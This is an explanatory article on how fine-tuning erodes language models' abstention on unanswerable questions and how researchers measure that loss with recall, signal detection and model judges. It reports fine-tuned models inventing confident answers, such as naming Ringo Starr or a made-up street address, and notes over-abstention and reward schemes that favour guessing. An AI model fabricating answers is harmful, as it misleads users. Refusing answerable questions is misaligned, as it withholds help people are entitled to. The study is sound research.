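# How fine-tuning erodes abstention on unanswerable questions, and how the loss is measured

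## What abstention is and how fine-tuning can change it

A large language model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because it has no reliable one. It may reply that it does not know, that the question leaves out a necessary detail, or that the question rests on a false assumption. Fine-tuning, or training a trained model further on new data, can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are unrelated to abstention.

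Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *SEAT*. They asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024, to name the person whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended well before that date. The model replied that it was "not aware of any information" about such an announcement and asked who Kevin Farrell was. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on questions and answers about invented contracts between invented companies, and asked again. One copy answered that it was the death of a 14-year-old boy, and another named Ringo Starr. Four more copies, trained with other methods, some of which were designed to prevent forgetting, also gave wrong answers, including one that named the Abraham Accords rather than a person. Shen and colleagues chose this exchange as an illustration, so it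 doesn't show how common the failure is.

### Abstaining and refusing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which shares its name with the collection of 20 test datasets it introduces, defines abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering the question. This includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, setting out several views on a matter of taste, and correcting a false assumption. For example, if someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention.

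*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention more broadly still, as the refusal to answer a query, including refusals to help with something harmful. Its formal scheme scores three things between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, *a*(*x*); how confident the model is in its draft answer, *c*(*x*, *y*); and how well the query and the answer fit human values, *h*. The system should abstain completely if any score is 0 and answer if all are 1. In between, the designer decides how to combine the scores. The studies of fine-tuning and unanswerable questions concern *a* and *c*. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison does so because of *h*, since an answer exists and the model may well have it.

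Researchers draw the line between abstention and safety refusal in different places. Wen and colleagues file requests for the model's personal opinions under human values, while Kirichenko and colleagues include subjective questions in their benchmark and leave safety refusals out. The two behaviours can also look the same. To separate them, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of nearly identical prompts. For example, both prompts might ask for a person's phone number, but in one the person does not exist and in the other the person is real and the number is private. The model should refuse both, for different reasons. Son and colleagues found that the internal signals behind the two kinds of refusal overlap but remain distinguishable. They also found that training safety refusal first and knowledge-based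 refusal second substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both.

So abstaining on unanswerable questions and refusing harmful requests need separate tests. Fine-tuning on harmless data makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests, a better-known finding that Wen and colleagues also report. That finding makes a similar loss of abstention more plausible but does not establish it.

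### Which questions call for abstention

Researchers tested machines on unanswerable questions well before chat models existed. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a given paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 of the questions to look answerable even though the paragraph did not contain the answer. For example, one question is about the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name. The tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph does name. The best system of the time scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting ones that the crowdworkers had planted.

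Those systems computed an explicit probability that the question had no answer, and abstained when it passed a threshold that the researchers could tune. A chat model usually has no such threshold. It abstains only through the words it produces, so any training that changes those words can also change its abstention.

In SQuAD 2.0, a question is unanswerable if the accompanying paragraph doesn't contain the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of questions with no accompanying paragraph. Its 1,032 unanswerable questions were chosen from 2,858 collected from sites such as Quora, and three annotators independently judged each of the 1,032 to have no answer. The dataset also has 2,337 answerable questions. AbstentionBench includes SQuAD 2.0 and many later datasets, sorted into six scenarios that Kirichenko and colleagues describe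 as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

| Scenario | Why a definite answer would be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What is the current audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? |
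| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a key fact | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? |
| Underspecified intent | The question does not make clear what the user means | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

### Unanswerable and unknown

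A question is unanswerable if no one can give a reliable answer from the available information, and unknown if it has an answer that the particular model being asked does not know. The question about the 2050 Olympics has no answer yet, but anyone with a web browser can find the answer to the stale question about a television series. The Kevin Farrell question is an unknown one.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, argue that the reason for abstaining should decide what a model does next. If the question is defective, the model should ask the user to repair it. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should look the answer up. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to label each abstention with its cause. A model that is good at recognising defective questions may still be poor at recognising its own limits. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small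 open model, scored 69.8 out of 100 on the first and 4.0 on the second. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 78.2 and 66.6.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses a common working definition, in which a question is known if the initial model answers it correctly before fine-tuning and unknown if it answers incorrectly. This definition counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Training can also legitimately move a question from one group to the other. Once Shen and colleagues had taught a model the address in an invented contract, the model should no longer abstain when asked for that address. Fine-tuning does damage when the model stops abstaining on questions about which it learned nothing.

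Studies of fine-tuning mix unanswerable questions with questions whose answers the model doesn't know, because experimenters need questions that the model could not have answered before training, and the surest way to get them is to invent the subject. The main test set of Shen and colleagues holds 187 questions about things that GPT-4 made up, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Nobody can answer these questions, but the results are used as evidence of how the model handles what it does not know. Shen and colleagues' contract questions fall between the two types, because the dataset supplies an answer that nobody could know without it.

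Scoring tends to hide the difference between the two kinds of abstention, because "I don't know" usually earns the same mark whether the model lacks the answer or the question has none. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that avoiding wrong answers and declining unanswerable questions require different signals, so the standard technique, which abstains when the model's measured uncertainty about its answer exceeds a threshold, cannot do both. If that is right, fine-tuning could damage one kind of abstention and spare the other, and a single combined score would not reveal it.

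### How training works and where abstention comes from

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how probable each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) is given the words so far. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training, typically done in stages, turns the base model into an assistant.

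Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts with example responses. For a prompt *x* and a response made of words *y*₁, *y*₂, …, the training program computes the loss

−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

which is large when the model finds the example response improbable. It then nudges the weights in the direction that makes the loss smaller, and repeats this many times. Only the examples enter the formula. In its plain form it contains nothing to hold the model's behaviour steady on other questions, and that is why a side effect on abstention is possible at all.

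Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. LoRA needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Where the model has a weight matrix *W*, LoRA uses *W* + *BA* (up to a scaling factor) and trains only *B* and *A*, which are long and thin. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can alter about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8, the setting Shen and colleagues used, trains 65,536. Even such a small addition can change old behaviour, as it did in the copy that named Ringo Starr, which was trained with LoRA.

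Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It can teach abstention through pairs in which an honest "I don't know" is marked as better than a confident, made-up answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes responses to problems such as mathematics exercises, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more probable. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer, and a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than either.

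Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining. The documented efforts come afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta taught abstention to the model family that includes the one in the opening example. The developers took a passage from the pretraining data, asked the model a question about it several times, and looked for answers that were informative but consistently wrong. They had the model write refusals to those questions and used the refusals as training data. Their stated aim at this stage was to make the model a better judge of what it had already learned, not to teach it more. Fine-tuning a model on new facts goes against that principle.

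Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 whose developers published the model from every stage. They measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. In the 70-billion-parameter version, average recall was 0.49 for the base model, 0.57 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.67 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 0.66 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.44, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.51. Most of the gain came during DPO, and in the smaller model supervised fine-tuning contributed none of it. On questions with underspecified context, however, recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained few prompts of that sort.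 Some of the gain elsewhere may be overstated, since Tülu's training data included examples from a dataset that also supplies part of the benchmark.

Fine-tuning can also make a model abstain too often. When developers train a model on "I don't know" responses, it may start to decline questions it could have answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists both excessive caution and continued invention of answers as known risks of this kind of training. Wen and colleagues cite work in which full fine-tuning produced too many refusals and LoRA reduced the problem. Fine-tuning therefore does not always lower abstention, and its effect depends heavily on what the training examples reward.

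### The claim in two parts

Engineers have long known that training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shen and colleagues propose that a model can also forget how to behave when it lacks knowledge, even while it keeps its knowledge and skills. Experiments can test this by checking whether abstention falls after training on unrelated data, and whether it falls before other abilities do.

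Testing whether abstention falls requires asking the model the same questions before and after training, and making sure that the training did not supply the answers. It is harder to decide whether the training data is unrelated to those questions. The invented contracts have nothing to do with Kevin Farrell, but the set consists of 400 questions about companies the model had never encountered, each with a definite answer. Before fine-tuning, the model abstained on questions of exactly this kind. The training therefore did more than add facts on another topic, because each of the 400 examples also replaced an abstention with an answer. When training data resembles the test questions in form, a fall in abstention is less surprising even if the subjects are unrelated, though it is no less harmful to users.

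To find out whether abstention falls before other abilities, such as arithmetic, researchers have to measure both at several points during training. Comparing the model only before and after training can show that abstention fell further, but not that it fell earlier.

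## How abstention is measured before and after fine-tuning

To measure abstention, researchers ask a model some questions it should abstain on and some it should answer, and count how often it abstains on each kind. Without the second kind, a model that said "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score. Each response falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model should have abstained and whether it did.

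| | Model abstains | Model gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question calls for abstention | Correct abstention | Missed abstention |
| Question is answerable | False abstention | Attempted answer |

Four common measures come from this table:

- Abstention recall is correct abstentions divided by all questions that call for abstention.
- Abstention precision is correct abstentions divided by all abstentions.
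- The false-abstention rate is false abstentions divided by all answerable questions.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), an average that is low if either number is low.

An attempted answer may be right or wrong. Accuracy on answerable questions is a separate measurement.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, a model abstains on 80 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones. Afterwards it abstains on 20 and 2, respectively. These numbers are invented to show how the measures can give conflicting results. The last two columns repeat the test with 900 answerable questions instead of 100, and the model still abstains on 10% of them before fine-tuning and 2% after.

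| | 100 answerable: before | 100 answerable: after | 900 answerable: before | 900 answerable: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| False-abstention rate | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Share of right decisions | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Precision rose slightly after training, although the model abstained far less often. Correct abstentions fell to a quarter of their earlier number and false abstentions fell to a fifth, so a slightly larger share of the remaining abstentions were correct. That rise could be chance, because the model abstained only 22 times after training. A researcher who reported only precision would miss the drop in abstention.

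Precision also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. With 900 answerable questions instead of 100, the model has nine times as many chances to abstain wrongly, and precision before training drops from 0.89 to 0.47 although the model is the same. Precision figures from test sets with different mixes are therefore not comparable.

The last row is the most misleading. It counts a decision as right if the model abstained on an unanswerable question or attempted an answerable one. In the larger test, the model gains 72 right decisions by abstaining less on answerable questions and loses 60 by answering unanswerable ones, so its score goes up. Recall and the false-abstention rate don't depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, because each is calculated from only one of the two types. Together they make up the model's operating point, which a before-and-after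 study should always report.

Researchers sometimes use these names for different measures. In their survey, Wen and colleagues also include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator of abstention recall, counting them as cases where the model should have abstained. If 15 of the model's 90 answers to answerable questions before training were wrong, recall by that formula would be 80 ÷ 115, or 0.70 instead of 0.80. A model's recall could then fall because its answers became less accurate, even if it abstained on the same questions.

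A related problem with scores that combine answering and abstaining is that they don't show how well a model chooses when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, so it answers 4.95% of all questions correctly and 0.05% incorrectly. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, so it answers 72% of all questions correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong answers.

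### Readiness to answer and ability to tell questions apart

Recall in the worked example could have fallen for two reasons. The fine-tuned model might distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions as well as before, but need stronger evidence that a question is unanswerable before it abstains. Or it might have become worse at telling them apart. The difference matters for repair, because a model that can still tell them apart might need only a small adjustment to make it abstain more often.

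Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It supposes that each question produces some amount of internal evidence in favour of abstaining. The amounts vary around a low average for answerable questions and around a higher average for unanswerable ones, and the model abstains whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, two numbers describe the model:

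discrimination, *d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-abstention rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(recall) + *z*(false-abstention rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is zero if the model abstains equally often on both kinds of question. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a higher value means a stronger bias against abstaining.

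Before training, *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and the criterion is 0.22. After training, *d*′ is −0.84 + 2.05 = 1.21 and the criterion is 1.45. Running the formulas backwards shows the effect each change would have had alone.

| | *d*′ | Criterion | Recall | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Only discrimination falls | 1.21 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
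| Only the criterion rises | 2.12 | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| After training | 1.21 | 1.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Under these assumptions, the greater readiness to answer accounts for most of the lost recall. The false-abstention rate helps separate the two changes, because greater readiness to answer lowers it and a poorer ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions raises it. If recall falls and false abstentions rise, that ability has certainly declined. If both fall, as in the example, a researcher has to calculate how much each change contributed.

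This is only an illustration. One operating point is not enough to tell whether the curves are normal or equally wide, and the result after training depends on two false abstentions. With one false abstention, *d*′ would be 1.48, and with four it would be 0.91. With none it would be infinite, so researchers often apply a loglinear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. The corrected *d*′ with no false abstentions would be 1.75. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this correction in a similar analysis of refusals of unsafe requests.

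Real models differ both in discrimination, which is how well they distinguish cases where they should act from cases where they should not, and in criterion, which is how readily they act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether models call an external tool when a request needs one. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion deliberately by adding a fixed direction to the internal activations of Mistral-24B, which raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% without changing its weights. Training four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way shifted the criterion with no significant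 change in discrimination, while training on correct answers changed both. Training can therefore make a model more likely to act without making it worse at distinguishing when it should, though the experiment does not show that ordinary fine-tuning works this way.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a comparison closer to abstention. It tests whether agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, recognise tasks on which they should not act. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, discrimination barely moved (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. This implies that recall fell from about 0.56 to 0.46, entirely because the newer model was readier to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, discrimination improved from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion rose from 0.13 to 0.47. The implied recall fell from about 0.71 to 0.66, so recall alone would make GPT-5.5 look worse at recognising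 when not to act, although it was better at telling those tasks from the rest. Model generations differ by much more than one round of fine-tuning, but the same calculation applies to a model before and after fine-tuning.

The criterion depends on the test as well as the model, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks. A set of obviously unanswerable questions puts the midpoint in a different place from a set of subtle ones. The wording of the prompt matters too. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an attempt to bias models' judgements of texts without affecting discrimination. The criterion moved most, but *d*′ also changed by 0.14 on average, and in 28 of 72 comparisons the change was larger than chance would readily explain. A change in *d*′ of that size after fine-tuning would be weak evidence of damage. The fall of 0.91 in the worked example would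 be much stronger evidence, if the test had enough questions to establish it.

Zhang and colleagues offer another way to separate the two changes, without using normal curves. They compare models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, and split the reduction in errors into two parts. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong when it answers all of them. After further training, it withholds 20 answers, 15 of which would have been wrong. Among the 80 it still gives, it corrects 4 more than it newly gets wrong. That leaves 40 − 15 − 4 = 21 errors. The 15 measure how well the model picks the questions to decline, and the 4 measure how much better it answers. The method is limited for studies of fine-tuning because it applies only to questions that have answers and requires a confidence score for each answer, so that the researcher can adjust one model's coverage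 to match the other's.

### Deciding whether a response is an abstention

All of these numbers depend on a person or program labelling each response correctly, which can be difficult. Wen and colleagues point to partial abstentions, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…", which don't fit well as either "answered" or "abstained".

The easiest method is string matching, in which a program searches each response for phrases such as "I'm not familiar with". Shen and colleagues used a list of phrases that the original model would typically produce when it lacked an answer, and also had people judge whether each response appropriately acknowledged a lack of knowledge. After they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, string matching scored abstention at 0.215 for a copy trained with LoRA and 0.068 for a copy trained with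 CLoRA, a variant meant to reduce forgetting. Human raters gave 0.127 and 0.162, which reverses the order. Where abstention had disappeared, both methods scored it at zero. String matching is therefore good enough to detect a total loss of abstention, but it is a poor way to rank models that still abstain sometimes.

String matching can also bias before-and-after comparisons. A phrase list based on the original model's wording detects that model's abstentions best, so if fine-tuning changes how the model words its abstentions, string matching will record a loss that did not happen. Shen and colleagues give an example of a valid abstention that string matching missed and the raters caught.

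Human raters handle unfamiliar wording much better, but they are slow and expensive. Most large studies now use a judge, a second language model that reads the question and response and labels whether the response is an abstention. The judge's instructions effectively define abstention, so small differences in them can change which responses count. Suppose a user asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight, and a model replies, "Assuming she weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg." The judge's instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "making assumptions" as a sign of abstention, so this reply could count as one. The instructions for AbstentionBench are nearly identical but do not list that sign.

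### AbstentionBench and its judge

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench, a large test of abstention, from 17 existing datasets and three of their own. To find the existing datasets, they searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty, shortlisted 82 datasets, and kept those in which at least some questions called for abstention. The benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Every question has a label for whether the model should abstain, and most of the answerable ones have reference answers.

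They created the three new datasets from mathematics and science problems that set out some facts before the final question. They kept each original problem and added a copy without those facts, so each unanswerable question has an answerable counterpart in the same style. For questions whose answers go out of date, they compared two versions of an existing dataset, one from before the models' training ended and one from after. They marked a question as calling for abstention if its answer had changed.

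The judge is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They used half to refine the judge and the other half to test it. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. With only 150 test responses, the true figure could plausibly be from 83% to 93%.

A 12% error rate in the judge makes a large change look smaller. If the judge mislabelled 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a true recall of 0.80 would be measured as 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.73, and a true recall of 0.20 as 0.27, so a fall of 60 points would appear as 46. The distortion is worse for rare events. False-abstention rates of 0.10 and 0.02 would be measured as 0.20 and 0.14, and measured precision would fall from 0.79 to 0.67 even though true precision rises. Such a judge can detect a large fall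 in recall but cannot reliably measure a small false-abstention rate, so it cannot support a precise estimate of *d*′ either.

The judge's actual error rate was higher on abstentions than on ordinary answers. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the responses it labelled as abstentions were abstentions. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that it mislabelled about 9% of ordinary answers. At those rates, a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.20 would be measured as a fall from 0.68 to 0.24. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o as judges. Both models had almost the same accuracy as the original judge (88% and 89%), but they found only 75% and 77% of the abstentions and mislabelled fewer ordinary answers. Changing the judge halfway through a study could by itself create an apparent drop in recall.

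The 88% comes from a check on responses by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which write full, conversational replies. Models fine-tuned on short factual answers often reply in a few words, and the judge may be more or less accurate on those. The judge also receives the question's label, with a warning that it may be wrong. The label could still bias the judge toward counting a borderline reply to an unanswerable question as an abstention, which would make every model tested look better at abstaining. The judge in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* is given only the question and the response.

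### When a model denies the premise

Some responses decline to answer but still state something false. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, built a test from the player-edited wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. The models could consult only the pages that existed on 31 March 2025. The test has 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about things first documented on later pages. One question concerns copper horse armour, which entered the wiki in July 2025. A good response says that the available text lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper. Qwen3 32B instead replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection, when it actually gives 4 points.

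Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. It is appropriate when the premise is false, as with leopards that have wings, but here the model had no way to know whether it was. The judge in AbstentionBench follows instructions that count questioning the premise as abstention, so it could credit this reply. If fine-tuning moved a model from "I can't find that" to "that doesn't exist", the model would become more misleading, but a measure that counts both replies as abstention could show no change.

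DeclineCraft's main measure, the Correct Abstention Rate, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model acknowledges that it lacks the knowledge, without denying the premise or offering an unsupported answer. When Thakur and colleagues also counted premise denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held up, but their findings about the effect of reasoning changed. Their judge matched the majority of three human raters on 96% of 70 responses, and most disagreements were over replies that first admitted ignorance and then denied the premise.

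The second measure, the Answerable Attempt Rate, is the share of answerable questions that the model tries to answer. It equals one minus the false-abstention rate, except that DeclineCraft counts a premise denial on an answerable question as an attempt. Both measures are needed because abstaining more often on all questions raises the first and lowers the second. One model trained to abstain scored 89.3% on the first and 43.6% on the second. DeclineCraft reports the accuracy of the answers separately.

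### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair before-and-after test changes only the model's weights. In practice, several other things tend to change too, and each can produce a difference in abstention on its own.

A fair comparison uses the same prompt for the original and fine-tuned models, including any system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with no significant loss of precision. If a researcher used such a prompt only for the original model, the result would look like damage from training. Any supplied documents should also be the same, since giving models five retrieved passages in DeclineCraft raised the average Correct Abstention Rate from 17.1% to 56.4%. Some fine-tuned models come with their own prompt format, and testing the original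 model in a different one changes both the training and the format.

Explicit permission to abstain can greatly affect how often models do so. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding an extra option had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four options.

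Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option, rather than real uncertainty, triggers many of these abstentions. When they removed it and re-asked the same questions, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But this score also suggests that the models were unsure of many of the questions, since a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would do about as well. Either way, a study that offers "I don't know" only before fine-tuning, or only afterwards, can't separate the effect of the option from the effect of fine-tuning. The safest design tests the model with and without the option, both before and after fine-tuning.

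Decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, should also stay the same. Its main setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that raising the temperature in factual question answering changes discrimination as well as shifting the criterion. A researcher who changed the temperature between tests could therefore mistake its effect for either kind of damage. Kirichenko and colleagues sampled most responses at a temperature of 0.8 with a fixed random seed, and ran the judge at zero. The limit on response length matters for models that reason at length before they answer. DeclineCraft excludes responses cut off by the limit from both its rates, so a rise in their number after training could distort the comparison.

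The same judge should score the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same instructions and the same part of each response. A reasoning model's working often contains doubt even when its final answer is definite, so a judge given the working will record more abstentions than one given only the final reply. Because fine-tuning changes how a model writes, people should check a sample of responses from before and after training, preferably without knowing which is which.

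Finally, the test needs answerable controls, which should resemble the unanswerable questions. If the unanswerable questions are about absurd invented creatures and the controls are about capital cities, a model could tell them apart by strangeness alone. Thakur and colleagues generated both kinds of question in the same way. They compared three models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording. The controls must also be answerable by the model being tested. In DeclineCraft, the search found the relevant passage for only 91% of the answerable questions, so some of the abstentions counted as false may have been reasonable. In a study without supplied documents, the best controls are questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

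Using the same questions both times also lets the researcher track how the model's response to each one changes. In the worked example, recall fell from 0.80 to 0.20. That drop could come from 60 questions switching from abstention to answer with no other changes, or from 75 switching that way and 15 switching the other way. In the second case, the model now abstains on a largely different set of questions.

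## Fine-tuning on new facts and on conflicting sources

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of facts that neither model could have known. PISTOL has 20 questions and answers about each of 20 invented contracts, and TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. For the third set, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers about real events that Wikinews reported between January and June 2025, after the training data of both models ended. They then asked every copy the same 187 questions about made-up things that none of the three sets covers.

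After full fine-tuning, neither the human raters nor string matching found a single abstention in any of the six cases. LoRA left a few.

| Model | Training data | Full fine-tuning: abstention (human raters) | LoRA: abstention (human raters) | LoRA: abstention (string matching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | PISTOL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TOFU | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.215 |
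| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2025 news | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PISTOL | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TOFU | 0.000 | 0.152 | 0.236 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2025 news | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

After full fine-tuning there were no abstentions on 187 questions, so the true abstention rate is probably below 2%. The highest human-rated score after LoRA was 0.152, or about 28 of the 187 questions. In both models, LoRA did the least damage on TOFU, even though TOFU has ten times as many examples as PISTOL. The amount of new material alone therefore does not determine the loss of abstention. TOFU may do less damage because its answers are full sentences, which are closer to how a chat model normally writes.

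The test questions were fairly easy to recognise as unanswerable, since some of them call their subject "mythical" or "imaginary". Shen and colleagues also asked copies trained on the contracts about the invented authors, and copies trained on the invented authors about the contracts. Those questions contain no such hints, and Shen and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the methods they compared with their own did worse on them.

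The wrong answers resemble the training data. When asked for the delivery address in an unseen contract, the original Llama model replied that it had no access to the contract and asked for more details. The fully fine-tuned copy answered "953 Aupudl Street", which is similar to addresses in its training data such as "941 Tncnje Way".

### Limits of the evidence

Shen and colleagues trained every copy until it had almost memorised the data. ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answers and the training answers, was 1.000 in all six cases of full fine-tuning and between 0.995 and 1.000 with LoRA. Stopping training earlier might preserve more abstention and teach the model fewer of the facts, but the published scores come only from the end of training. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

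The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Shen and colleagues publish no abstention score for the original models. They say only that they checked beforehand that both models abstained on such questions. The original scores seem to have been high, since copies trained with their method, which penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, scored between 0.954 and 1.000.

Human raters counted a response as an abstention only if it clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and referred to the subject of the question, so a bare "I don't know" scored zero. This rule could have missed some abstentions by copies that had learned to reply briefly. It is unlikely to explain the zeros after full fine-tuning, because string matching found no abstentions there either.

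Shen and colleagues report no false-abstention rate for the copies trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Without that rate, and with recall at zero, nobody can tell from the responses whether these copies had lost the ability to recognise an unanswerable question or had only become much readier to answer. Their analysis of the models' internal activations suggests that the copies had lost at least some of the ability.

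The experiment also included no copy trained on facts the models already knew, written in the same format. Without that comparison, it can't show whether the new facts caused the damage or whether hundreds of short, definite answers of any kind would have done the same.

### How examples with answers teach answering

The loss formula for supervised fine-tuning suggests why the damage spreads to other subjects. When asked about an invented contract, the original Llama model usually begins with words such as "I apologize", but the training example begins with "941". Suppose the model at first gives "941" a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of −ln(0.0001), or 9.2. The model can bring this loss close to zero only by learning the address in the contract, but it can halve the loss without learning anything about the contract. If it stops apologising and spreads its probability evenly over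 a hundred plausible street numbers, "941" gets 1 in 100 and the loss falls to 4.6. These probabilities are illustrative, but the loss falls whenever the switch from apologising to guessing makes the correct number more probable.

Dropping the apology helps with all 400 examples, because every one of them has a definite answer, whereas learning an address helps with only one. The small adjustments toward answering add up over the dataset. The formula doesn't confine them to contracts, so if the model used to apologise because the names in a question were unfamiliar, the change will also affect other questions with unfamiliar names.

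One result fits this account. Shen and colleagues penalised changes in the model's behaviour on copies of the training questions that used different invented names. With this penalty, abstention after full fine-tuning on PISTOL was 0.630 instead of zero.

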